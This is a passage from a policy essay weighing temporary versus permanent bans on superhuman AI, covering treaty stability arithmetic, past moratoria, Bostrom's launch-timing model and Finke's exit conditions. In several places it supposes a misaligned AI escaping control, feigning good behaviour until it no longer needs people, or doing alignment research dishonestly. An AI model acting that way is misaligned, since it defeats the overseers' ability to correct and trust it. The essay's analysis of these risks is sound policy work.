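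In Gan's main example, the agreement can last about 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last almost 32 months, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth signing. If both sides do verified safety research, the agreement in the main example can last about 25 months, because cooperating becomes more valuable and cheating less tempting.

Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and they depend heavily on the assumption that chips keep accumulating. A treaty that also limited chip production should last longer. But the model shows a problem with Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause. The two governments could both want the pause and keep to it at first, yet find after two years that they could no longer rely on it.

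Governments may be less tempted to cheat than in an ordinary arms race. Carlsmith gives the example of two countries that each expect a 50 per cent chance of extinction if they build superintelligence first, 60 per cent if their rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. A country that trusts its rival to wait has a strong reason to wait too, because rushing would raise the risk by 40 percentage points. This reasoning holds only while both governments believe something like those numbers. A new leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated would see a benefit in rushing and no risk.

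### Small yearly risks add up

Suppose a ban has the same chance, *p*, of collapsing each year. Its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 5 per cent, the ban has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
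| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

Nobody has measured this risk for an AI ban, and the 5 per cent in the table is only an illustration. But with any constant yearly risk above zero, a ban is certain to collapse eventually. Even a treaty with a 1 per cent yearly risk, which would be very stable by the standards of international politics, would probably not last a century.

Restraint is not mathematically certain to fail, however, because the annual risk of collapse could decline. If it started at 5 per cent and fell steadily, halving every ten years, the ban would have about a 47 per cent chance of never collapsing. The risk could fall like this if institutions became established, companies moved on to other products and a generation grew up regarding superhuman AI as unthinkable.

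Cheaper AI, by contrast, raises the risk that a ban fails. If the annual risk starts at 1 per cent and grows by a tenth each year, the ban has a 56 per cent chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 82 per cent if the risk stays at 1 per cent. For a ban to last indefinitely, enforcement has to keep improving faster than cheating gets easier.

The model also treats collapse as final, but governments could notice a violation, stop it and restore the ban. Whether they could do so in time depends on how much progress the violator had made.

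### What permanence would take

Even MIRI's leaders don't expect enforcement to last forever. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page titled *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* begins "No. Some other off-ramp will be needed." Researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to make AI eventually, perhaps by studying existing models, or a rogue actor would get around the ban. MIRI's preferred way out is to use the time to make future researchers much more intelligent through biotechnology.

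On the page about If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, MIRI concedes that humanity could in theory stay at its present level of competence forever, but guesses that this would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities". Even without such control, MIRI thinks it would be a poor choice, because humanity's descendants should be free to explore the stars and become what they wish.

At first, inspectors would need access to data centres. Once a few chips were enough to build superhuman AI, they would need access to offices and universities, and later to homes. Controls on algorithms would have to cover what scientists read, write and discuss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing about easily available technologies that could destroy civilisation, imagined a world in which everyone must wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings, and officers watch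 anyone who behaves suspiciously. Few campaigners for an AI ban want anything like this. But Carlsmith also thinks that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that no illicit project exists quickly becomes "extremely scary in itself", even if AI tools protected some of people's privacy.

A government could accept less confidence and less surveillance. It would then be accepting a higher yearly risk that the ban fails.

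### Short pauses and lasting bans

Past moratoria on technology have tended either to end quickly or to become lasting bans. Biologists lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, soon after they agreed on safety rules. Many countries' bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of embryos for pregnancy have lasted, and nobody knows when or whether they will end. A pause can also become permanent without anyone planning it. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors shut for three months. It never restarted them, and it closed its last reactors in 2023.

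Some restraints fail and are later restored. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, but in 1963 all three signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

Three moratoria are especially useful for judging exit conditions, because each began with a statement of what had to happen next.

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air between mammals. Federal laboratories had had a series of accidents that summer, including one that may have exposed dozens of government staff to anthrax. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, and agencies could make exceptions for research that public health or national security urgently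 required.

The government commissioned a long assessment of the risks and benefits. Its biosecurity advisers reported in 2016 that only a small share of the experiments needed extra oversight. In January 2017 the White House published guidance on reviewing such experiments and said agencies could lift the pause once they adopted a suitable review process. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted one that December, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause the same day.

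The pause therefore ended as planned, when its condition was met. But the condition was a procedure that didn't require anyone to show that the experiments were safe, and scientists went on disagreeing about whether they were. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to again suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a stricter policy. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would similarly end once a department was working and had rules, so it too could end without anyone showing that the AI is safe. It would be harder to enforce, because private companies pay for most frontier AI, whereas in 2014 the government could stop the research by withholding its own money.

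In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium on commercial whaling, setting catch limits at zero starting with the 1985–86 season. It promised to keep the decision under review, based on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, it was to assess the effect on whale stocks and consider setting new limits.

By the early 1990s, a little late, the commission's Scientific Committee had designed a cautious method for calculating catches from a stock's estimated size and hunting history. The method allowed no hunting of stocks below 54 per cent of their original size. The committee recommended it unanimously, and its chairman resigned when the commission did not adopt it in 1993. The commission accepted the method a year later but would not use it until members agreed on an inspection system, and those negotiations eventually broke down.

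By then, many members opposed commercial whaling regardless of the state of whale stocks. In 2018 the commission voted 40 to 27 to declare commercial whaling no longer necessary. Japan left the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway was never bound by the 1982 decision because it had formally objected, and it had resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

A scientific consensus was not enough to end this moratorium. The text required the commission only to *consider* new limits, and adopting them took three-quarters of the votes. If an AI treaty promised to review its ban once researchers had solved alignment, the ban could easily stay in place after the review, particularly if people had come to dislike superhuman AI for other reasons. Countries that had joined expecting a temporary halt would then have a reason to leave.

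California's bar on new nuclear plants has the most purely technical condition. A 1976 law forbids them until the state's Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated means of disposing of high-level nuclear waste. The commission found in 1978 that there was none. Power companies challenged the law. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear plants for radiation safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because it accepted that California was worried about the cost of plants with nowhere to send their waste.

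In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate for a national nuclear waste repository. Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it. Finland has since built a deep repository for its own spent fuel, but that does not satisfy California's law, which requires approval from the US government. At the end of 2025, the state's ban on new nuclear plants was still in force, although legislators had introduced bills to exempt small reactors. Diablo Canyon, which the law exempted, was California's only nuclear plant still running.

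So a ban can have a clear technical condition for ending and still last half a century. Politics may have been a bigger obstacle than engineering, since the people who wanted new reactors in California could not make the federal government open a waste repository. A conditional ban on superhuman AI would face the same danger if it depended on alignment research that nobody had the money or permission to do.

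None of these cases shows that a long ban must fail. California's has held for decades, and the whaling moratorium survived Japan's departure. But both were easier to keep than a ban on superhuman AI would be. A reactor is hard to hide, and California could get its electricity elsewhere. Reactors and whaling ships also don't get several times cheaper to build every year.

The bans on whaling and on gene-edited babies could also tolerate some violations. Norway's whaling has not undone the recovery of whales elsewhere. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes. He went to prison, and the bans on such work remained in place in most of the world. A ban on superhuman AI might survive many small violations, such as an illegal cluster or an oversized training run, but it might not survive one project that succeeded in building such an AI,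 because a misaligned system that escaped control could prevent anyone from restoring the ban.

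## If restraint could be permanent, should it be?

If a worldwide ban on superhuman AI could be enforced for as long as people wanted, it would remove the danger, but it would also rule out whatever good superhuman AI might bring. The greatest loss would probably be in medicine. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, including ageing. Supporters of a permanent ban have to show that avoiding the danger is worth giving up these benefits forever, whereas supporters of a conditional ban only have to justify delaying them.

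### Bostrom's go/no-go model

In Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), Tamlyn Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks surgery is a better comparison. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses a dangerous operation will die. He argues that everyone alive today is in the patient's position, because without a medical revolution they will die within a few decades.

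The simplest version of Bostrom's model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, so somebody who stayed that healthy would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

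(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. At a 90 per cent risk, for example, people would have a one-in-ten chance of 1,400 years. That averages out at 140 years, still more than three times what they have now.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success increased the years people had left only from 40 to 60, perhaps because ageing turned out to be incurable, the cut-off would fall to about 33 per cent.

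More generally, launching beats never launching when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life counts for half as much if it is 23 years away, and for almost nothing if it is two centuries away. Adding that rate to both *m*₀ and *m*₁ gives the discounted rows below.

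| Years left after success | Quality of life afterwards | Yearly discount | Highest risk worth taking, by life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | Same as now | None | 97% |
| 1,400 | Twice as good | None | 99% |
| 1,400 | Same as now | 3% | 44% |
| 1,400 | Twice as good | 3% | 72% |
| 60 | Same as now | None | 33% |
| 60 | Twice as good | None | 67% |
| 60 | Same as now | 3% | 15% |

Estimates of the real risk fall in the middle of this range. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. With that figure in the model, a launch that could bring 1,400 years of life raises life expectancy from 40 years to 700, while one that could bring only 60 years lowers it to 30. Even with the 1,400 years, a 3 per cent discount rate makes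 never launching the better choice. Two people who accept Irving's estimate could therefore disagree about a permanent ban because one of them expects medicine to defeat ageing or cares more about the distant future.

The model also leaves out a third option, launching later. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary and assumes that safety research makes steady progress, never launching is no longer the best choice, because the risk eventually falls below the cut-off, although in one pessimistic case this takes 142 years. In these versions, never launching is best only if the risk is high and safety research makes no progress, though it would also be best if progress stalled while the risk was still above the cut-off. Bostrom's arithmetic can therefore support a permanent ban, but only for someone who expects alignment research to fail.

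Bostrom writes that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't on its own support any particular policy. The model counts only people who are alive now, and it omits the side effects of trying to impose a ban or a pause. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work. In reply to critics under the forum version, he said that counting only existing people was not the view he would endorse all things considered, though he thought it worth working out as one part of a more complicated morality.

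Critics doubt that readers will remember the limits of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicted in a LessWrong comment that people would quote its surgery analogy as a general case for speed and fall back on the careful version when challenged. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made the same complaint more angrily. He argued that Bostrom must take responsibility for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, since a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the other half is published.

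### Do people want another thousand years?

In the undiscounted model, 1,400 years of life are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Few people seem to value their lives like this. Bostrom concedes that hardly anyone would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Häggström imagines asking an ordinary person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects them to react with disbelief rather than name a figure, even 1 per cent.

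Häggström is guessing the result of a survey he did not carry out, but his guess identifies a gap in the model. Bostrom adds a correction for people who value each extra year less than the last, using a typical figure from health economics. The correction makes waiting more attractive without changing the overall pattern. But nobody has measured how people value the nine-hundredth year of a life, so the correction extrapolates far beyond the lifespans anyone has experienced.

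Some people hold a stronger view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. On that view, superintelligence would benefit a healthy 30-year-old mainly by making their years better, not by giving them more, and a failed launch would take away the 40 years they would otherwise have had before 70. This makes the case for launching soon much weaker.

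Bostrom thinks the full cup argument is wrong because the miseries of old age are not inherent to age itself. People who expect pain and loneliness at 85 may not want to live to 120, but they might if they were healthy and their friends were still alive. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. Old people seem to value staying alive more than others suppose.

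The study also undermines Bostrom's claim that people in poor health have less to lose from a dangerous launch and should accept more risk. Someone who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health values a year of illness at least eleven-twelfths as much as a healthy one. For that person, excellent health would make life at most about 9 per cent better, far less than twice as good.

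Another objection is that the model omits outcomes worse than death. One commenter on LessWrong argued that a near miss could lead to one, for example if a few powerful people aligned the AI to themselves and used it to dominate everyone else for ever. Anyone who gives such outcomes much weight will want a lower cut-off than any in the table. The objection supports waiting until the danger is small, though someone who believed that power over a superintelligence would always corrupt its owners could take it as a reason never to build one.

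### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it?

Many people have far more or far less than the average of 40 years left to live. Suppose again that success would add 20 years to everyone's life. Somebody with 10 years left would gain on average from a launch with up to a 67 per cent chance of killing everyone, but somebody with 60 years left would gain only if the risk was below 25 per cent. Bostrom accepts that an earlier launch is generally in the interest of the old, the sick and the poor, and a later one in the interest of the young and comfortable. He thinks that giving extra weight to people who are worse off, as many theories of justice do, favours launching sooner.

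The launch would still expose everyone to the same danger at once, including people who wanted no part of it. Bostrom notes that *x* in the model can stand for either a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies or the certain death of 97 per cent of people, since both leave the same average life expectancy. Most people would regard the second as mass murder, even if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. The first is arguably worse, because it would probably end humanity.

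In real surgery, the patient decides whether to have the operation. Kulveit objected that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, a planner works out the patient's interests and schedules the operation. Bostrom replied that one can analyse the trade-offs without saying who should make the choice, and that the patient may want the analysis. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but good odds would not justify operating on an unwilling patient.

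Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. He does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a complete ban. His objection therefore supports delay, because it would no longer apply if most people were persuaded that the risk was low enough. Consent also counts against a permanent ban. Someone dying of cancer might object to losing the chance of a cure, and people born in the next century will have had no vote on a ban intended to bind them.

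### Counting future people

A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Each would have had grounds to gamble humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality, and one would probably have lost. People alive now exist because their ancestors did not take that gamble.

If future generations count, the tolerable risk is much lower. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers a case in which the danger of deploying the AI falls by a tenth each year, and humanity has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of going extinct for other reasons. Each year of waiting then removes a tenth of the remaining danger from AI but adds 0.1 percentage points of background risk, so waiting is worthwhile until the danger from AI falls to about 1 per cent. Binder observes that people who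 care mainly about their own survival will accept a higher risk, because their own chance of dying in any year is much higher than humanity's chance of going extinct.

However, counting future people doesn't make a permanent ban more attractive than a long one. The background risk of 0.1 per cent a year continues for as long as the ban does, giving humanity about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the next century but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years. If an aligned superintelligence could remove that risk, as Bostrom hopes, launching one with a 10 per cent chance of disaster would carry about the same risk as 105 years of waiting. A century's delay to make the launch safe could easily be worthwhile, but under a permanent ban extinction would eventually be almost certain.

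The 0.1 per cent is an illustration, and people might reduce the real figure by other means, such as better defences against pandemics. A ban could then last much longer without causing more deaths than it prevented. Concern for future generations still makes a delay easier to justify but a permanent ban harder to justify, because a permanent ban would limit their future.

### The future that never happens

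Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Everyone now alive would die, assuming nothing else defeats ageing, but humanity has survived the death of every previous generation. Treating a world without superintelligence as equivalent to extinction therefore overstates the loss, since billions of people would still be born in it each century and many would be glad to have lived.

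Permanent restraint could still mean an enormous loss. Besides cures for diseases, Bostrom imagines a world far richer than today's, in which people keep their youth and their friends for centuries. MIRI's leaders, who want the strictest ban, mostly agree with Bostrom about the future they want. The two sides disagree by decades or perhaps centuries about when to build superintelligence, but neither argues that it should never be built.

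A more urgent version of the argument appeared on 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic announced its six-week delay. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) calls never developing superintelligence a worse fate than a moderate existential risk, and thinks a pause now would probably lead to it. In wolajacy's view, steadily improving chips and a huge rise in investment drive AI progress. The investment depends on market sentiment, and wolajacy thinks the recent crisis around Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, showed how easily investors take fright. If a pause broke the momentum, they might not come back, and only the slow improvement of chips would be left to drive progress.

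This is a reasonable worry about the next decade, but it doesn't show that the loss would be permanent. If chips keep improving, the same AI systems would get cheaper each year until somebody could afford them without a boom. The same trend makes a ban hard to enforce, and it is hard to believe both that superintelligence will become too cheap to prevent and that humanity will miss its only chance to build it. Wolajacy's argument also applies only to moderate risks, so it doesn't justify going ahead at Irving's 50 per cent.

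People could also lose a future by repeatedly putting it off. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who fully intends to get in, but not just yet. At each planned launch date, the danger would feel immediate and the benefits distant, so officials might postpone the launch again. They are unlikely to be very old or very sick, so they would personally lose little by waiting. Competition would normally prevent endless delay, but a single international body with the power to decide would have no competitors. Supporters of a conditional ban have the most reason to worry about this, because repeated delay would make their ban permanent without anyone having chosen that.

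### Could superintelligence be impossible to control?

The best argument for permanent restraint is that no amount of research will make superintelligence safe. Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, has made this case for years, and Hunt summarises it in Scientific American. Researchers can't fully explain how today's AI systems work or predict what they will do, and both tasks get harder as the systems become more capable. So no safeguard is certain to work. A system much cleverer than its designers would find whatever gap they had left. A single failure could be irreversible, because the system might be powerful enough to prevent any correction.

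The evidence for this argument is too weak to support its conclusion. According to SciTechDaily, Yampolskiy reviewed the scientific literature extensively and found no proof that AI can be safely controlled. That is a good reason not to build superintelligence on the assumption that somebody will work out how to control it, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible. People also had no proof that heavier-than-air flight was possible until somebody achieved it.

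Unpredictability is also a weaker argument for permanent restraint than it looks. Passengers can't predict a pilot's every movement, but they have good reason to expect a safe landing because they know the pilot is trying to land safely and has done so on thousands of other flights. Alignment research aims for similar confidence about an AI system's goals. Yampolskiy would presumably reply that superintelligence has no such track record, and that an untrustworthy system would have every reason to behave well until it no longer needed people. How much unpredictability matters therefore depends on whether researchers can learn to read a system's goals directly instead of inferring them from good behaviour.

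A superintelligence with a 0.1 per cent chance each year of escaping control would probably escape within a thousand years. Stop AI's demand for permanent safety rests on this kind of arithmetic, but a ban with any constant yearly chance of collapse would also probably fail eventually. Either risk might fall as people gained experience. Jan Leike, then a head of safety at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that the useful distinction is between "good enough" and "not good enough". Insisting on a perfect guarantee means ruling out superintelligence for ever, regardless of the evidence.

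Yampolskiy's position is milder than some of his headlines. The essay in Nautilus called control "impossible", but he told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of aligned, controllable AI from 1 per cent to perhaps 2 per cent, and that this might be better than nothing. Hunt thought one in a trillion and two in a trillion were more realistic. Yampolskiy also wants developers to slow or suspend their work until they can assure safety and establish controls, according to UofL News' *Q&A*. This is formally a call for a temporary pause, but he doubts that its condition will ever be met.

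Yampolskiy's odds are bad enough to support a long ban even in Bostrom's model. If every failure of control killed everyone, a 2 per cent chance of success would mean a 98 per cent chance of death. This is above the model's 97 per cent cut-off, so launching would shorten the average life despite the prospect of living 1,400 years if it succeeded. But one more percentage point of success would be about enough to reverse the answer. Small improvements in alignment therefore matter even to somebody as pessimistic as Yampolskiy, unless he is certain that there will be no more.

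MIRI's researchers are nearly as pessimistic about the present. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky likewise expected everyone to die if someone built it under "anything remotely like the current circumstances". But both statements would stop applying if the methods improved enough, so they support a strict and possibly very long ban, but not a permanent one.

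### Would narrower AI be enough?

A permanent ban gives up less if people can get the benefits some other way. Campaigners such as Aguirre want to keep AI as a tool, and specialised systems for biology might produce many of the cures that Bostrom attributes to superintelligence. Several commenters on LessWrong complained that his main calculations ignore this possibility. One asked why he had modelled safety research in such detail and treated medical progress without superintelligence as a side issue.

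Bostrom tests what happens if death rates fall before the launch, and agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He notes that this progress has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

His go/no-go rule shows how much difference this could make. If ordinary medicine and narrower AI gave people 700 years of life, a superintelligence that offered 1,400 would be worth at most a 50 per cent risk. If they gave nine-tenths of that, or 1,260 years, the cut-off would be 10 per cent. Both cases still support "not yet", because a developer who got the risk down to 5 per cent would meet either standard. Narrower AI supports "never" only if it can supply practically everything worth having, because superintelligence would then not be worth even a very small chance of extinction.

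Nobody knows whether specialised AI tools could provide most of the benefits people hope to get from superhuman AI. A specialised tool may be enough to cure a disease, but reducing the risk of war or managing a dangerous new technology may require the kind of broad judgement that makes an AI system dangerous. Supporters of a ban could reasonably answer that humanity should find out how much specialised tools can do before trying anything riskier. That would take decades, but people would then have a much better idea of what they would give up by never building superhuman AI.

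### Handing over control

Some people would oppose superintelligence even if it were perfectly safe. Häggström, in *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, describes building it as abdicating humanity's role as the most intelligent species on the planet. He thinks a lot depends on alignment, but others object to the abdication itself. If an AI system made better decisions than any parliament, court or parent, people might keep their roles but gradually stop deciding anything. Even if the system were benevolent and ran the world well, it could leave them with nothing important to do.

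Kulveit mentions a related wish, to live in a world one can understand. Bostrom answered that AI could explain the world better than anyone does now, and that most people already depend on devices and institutions they don't understand. This answer doesn't address authority. A patient may understand a doctor's explanation and still mind having no say in the treatment. Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* argues that human life could stay meaningful after machines take over all the work. Häggström suspects that most readers would react to its scenarios with something closer to "yuck".

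Better alignment, at least as researchers usually understand it, would not resolve this objection, so the objection supports permanent restraint more directly than the fear of losing control does. An AI system designed to leave important choices to people might resolve it in part, but people would have to keep wanting to make those choices even when a better answer was always available.

People disagree about what makes a life worth living. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that many religious and conservative people find biological immortality repellent. Others would give up a good deal of control to save a dying child. A permanent ban would settle the matter in favour of the first group for all future generations, and building superintelligence would settle it in favour of the second. But a generation that values its independence can keep the ban and still leave its grandchildren free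 to lift it, whereas if it gives up control to a superintelligence, they may have no way to take it back.

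## Does every credible way out depend on alignment?

A generation that is free to lift a ban on superhuman AI still has to decide when to lift it. The obvious time is when researchers can align such a system and show that they have done so. A ban could also end because a set date had passed, a rival country was catching up, or scientists had concluded that the danger was smaller than they had feared. If any of these led safely to superhuman AI without progress on alignment, restraint would not need alignment research.

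Few people have studied how an AI agreement should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that earlier work focused on the restrictions, and that some people see the lack of consensus about how to end one as an obstacle to any agreement.

### Raising the limit or ending it

Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computation that anyone may use to train an AI system. They could then loosen the agreement by raising the cap in steps. Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition, and a condition for ending the agreement a termination condition. Termination needs much stronger evidence, because governments have to be confident about everything that anyone might build afterwards, while doubling the cap only requires them to be confident about systems slightly more capable than the ones they know.

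Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy: governments meet the condition when the danger has really fallen, and only then. This has to hold even if companies try to satisfy the wording without the substance, or if somebody who likes the ban tries to keep the condition unmet.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether they have met it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a country that changes its mind about AI has some way to leave.
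- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

Finke ranks accuracy first and precedent last, assuming that the governments fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Accuracy and verifiability tend to conflict, because measuring research progress is much harder than checking the date.

Past treaties offer little help in deciding when to end restraint on AI. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer, and found none with criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most instead explain how a dissatisfied country can leave. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President Bush argued that it hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states, not that it had achieved its purpose.

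The gap is less surprising given that the countries that banned biological weapons weren't waiting for a safe version, so they had no reason to specify when the ban should end. Many supporters of a ban on superhuman AI, however, do want the technology eventually. The closest precedents are probably the whaling moratorium, which promised a review, and California's law on nuclear waste. Neither is in Finke's survey.

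A treaty can also have no condition for ending, as with the United Nations Charter. Finke rates the amount of precedent for this as low in the text but medium in the summary table. Even without such a condition, international law lets the parties end a treaty at any time if they all consent. A country might also try to leave by arguing that circumstances had fundamentally changed in a way nobody foresaw. One likely example, according to Finke, is a country outside the agreement getting a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have.

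Finke graded six of the endings below. The last column separately classifies the endings by whether people would have made superhuman AI safe, avoided building it, or left the danger to whoever builds it next.

| What ends the restraint | Accuracy | Verifiability | What people have done about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, unless every party consents | Medium | High | Avoided it, while the ban holds |
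| A fixed date | Low | High | Passed it on |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | Passed it on |
| Years without AI incidents | Medium | High | Passed it on |
| A single international project | Medium | High | Passed it on to the project |
| Progress in preparedness, including alignment | High | Medium | Reduced it |
| Enhanced researchers or emulated brains | Not graded | Not graded | Passed it on to better researchers |
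| Evidence that the danger is smaller than people feared | Not graded | Not graded | Found that it was never so large |
| Settling for narrower AI | Not graded | Not graded | Avoided it |

Finke does not choose among the options, but recommends a five-year agreement to give governments time to work out the conditions for relaxing it. A new organisation would propose these conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic harm to society. If the countries could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

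The proposal is modelled on the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which countries mostly promised to do research. They agreed on binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order, imposing the limits at once and leaving the conditions for later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. The drawback is that an extension needs agreement. If the talks failed, a country that wanted the limits gone could refuse to extend them, and the restraint would end without any finding that AI had become safer.

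### Exits that pass the danger on

A fixed end date gives researchers time, but reaching it doesn't show that they used the time well. Finke adds that developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend the last years preparing for its end, so governments might have to restrict those preparations too. Otherwise, capabilities could jump suddenly just as the rules expired.

Years without serious incidents during the restraint would be evidence mostly about whether people can manage existing AI, which they would still be using. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI-related incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. If that number fell to almost nothing, it would show that institutions had become good at stopping people from misusing AI of roughly today's capability. It would not show how a much more capable system would behave, particularly one that had reason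 to behave well while it was weak. Someone who wanted the restraint to continue could also easily spoil the record by causing incidents on purpose.

A single international project would remove one of the main reasons for haste. Companies now say they would like to spend more time on safety but cannot, because competitors would overtake them. A project without competitors could stop whenever its results looked bad. It would still have to decide when to continue, so Finke concludes that such a project reduces the danger only indirectly. The condition could also be hard to meet, because the project might become powerful relative to any of its members, and governments rarely set out to create such a body. If the agreement required a particular country to join before the restraint could end, that country could prolong the restraint by staying out.

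In a crisis, governments are most likely to leave the agreement because a rival is catching up. In Finke's example, a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The fastest such centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which would give members time to stay ahead. MIRI's draft treaty requires three times as much notice.

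Leaving might be the right decision. In Carlsmith's example of two rival countries, a government that could not stop its rival would do better to build first, because that lowers the chance of extinction from 60 to 50 per cent, but it would still be accepting that 50 per cent risk. Carlsmith also thinks a regime might reasonably change its safety standards when unapproved projects are catching up. This would mean accepting more risk because the alternative had become worse.

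Alignment research would be especially valuable to a government in that position. It might have only months to act, and the chance of disaster would depend on what researchers had already learned. If earlier work had cut its own risk of disaster from 50 to 20 per cent, the same forced exit would be far less dangerous. So the possibility of restraint ending without alignment is a reason to do alignment research early.

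### People clever enough to solve it

MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, think alignment is solvable in principle but well beyond today's researchers, so they would instead use the time to make future researchers more intelligent through biotechnology. They explain their reasoning in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when today's researchers feel sure of a solution, their confidence is poor evidence that they have one. Alchemists thought they were close to turning lead into gold and could not tell from their own reasoning how far away they were. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and learn from them, but a mistake about superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann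 would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting a clever idea to work when it would not.

*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, proposes creating many people seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability. On an ordinary bell curve, about one person in a trillion is that able. Only around 100 billion people have ever lived, so there has probably never been one. Nobody can test what such a person could do, and the bell curve may not mean much so far from the average.

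The plan avoids one serious difficulty with having AI systems do the alignment research, which is that nobody knows whether a capable AI system would try to do the work honestly. Enhanced researchers would have ordinary human brains and emotions, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares describe people as "pre-aligned". They accept that a small group of very clever people might try to seize power. To reduce that risk, they would start with people who were visibly altruistic, enhance intelligence slowly, and put the researchers in a well-designed institution. Carlsmith is more worried, because the argument that power is useful for almost any goal applies to people as well as to AI. A modest difference in values could matter a great deal if one side were much more capable.

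Even if all this went well, the enhanced researchers would still have to solve alignment. In Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal, they are supposed to work out how to build a superintelligence that is "truly aligned and stable". Enhancement changes who does this work and improves their odds of success, but it does not give the world a way to end the restraint if they fail.

Everyone else would also have to decide whether to believe the researchers. Suppose they announced in 2060 that they had solved alignment, but nobody of ordinary intelligence could follow the proof. A government could check their honesty and their record on easier problems, but it would have to take the proof itself on trust. This is less worrying than trusting an AI system's proof that AI is safe, since people have long experience of judging one another. It would still be hard to persuade China to trust researchers raised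 in California.

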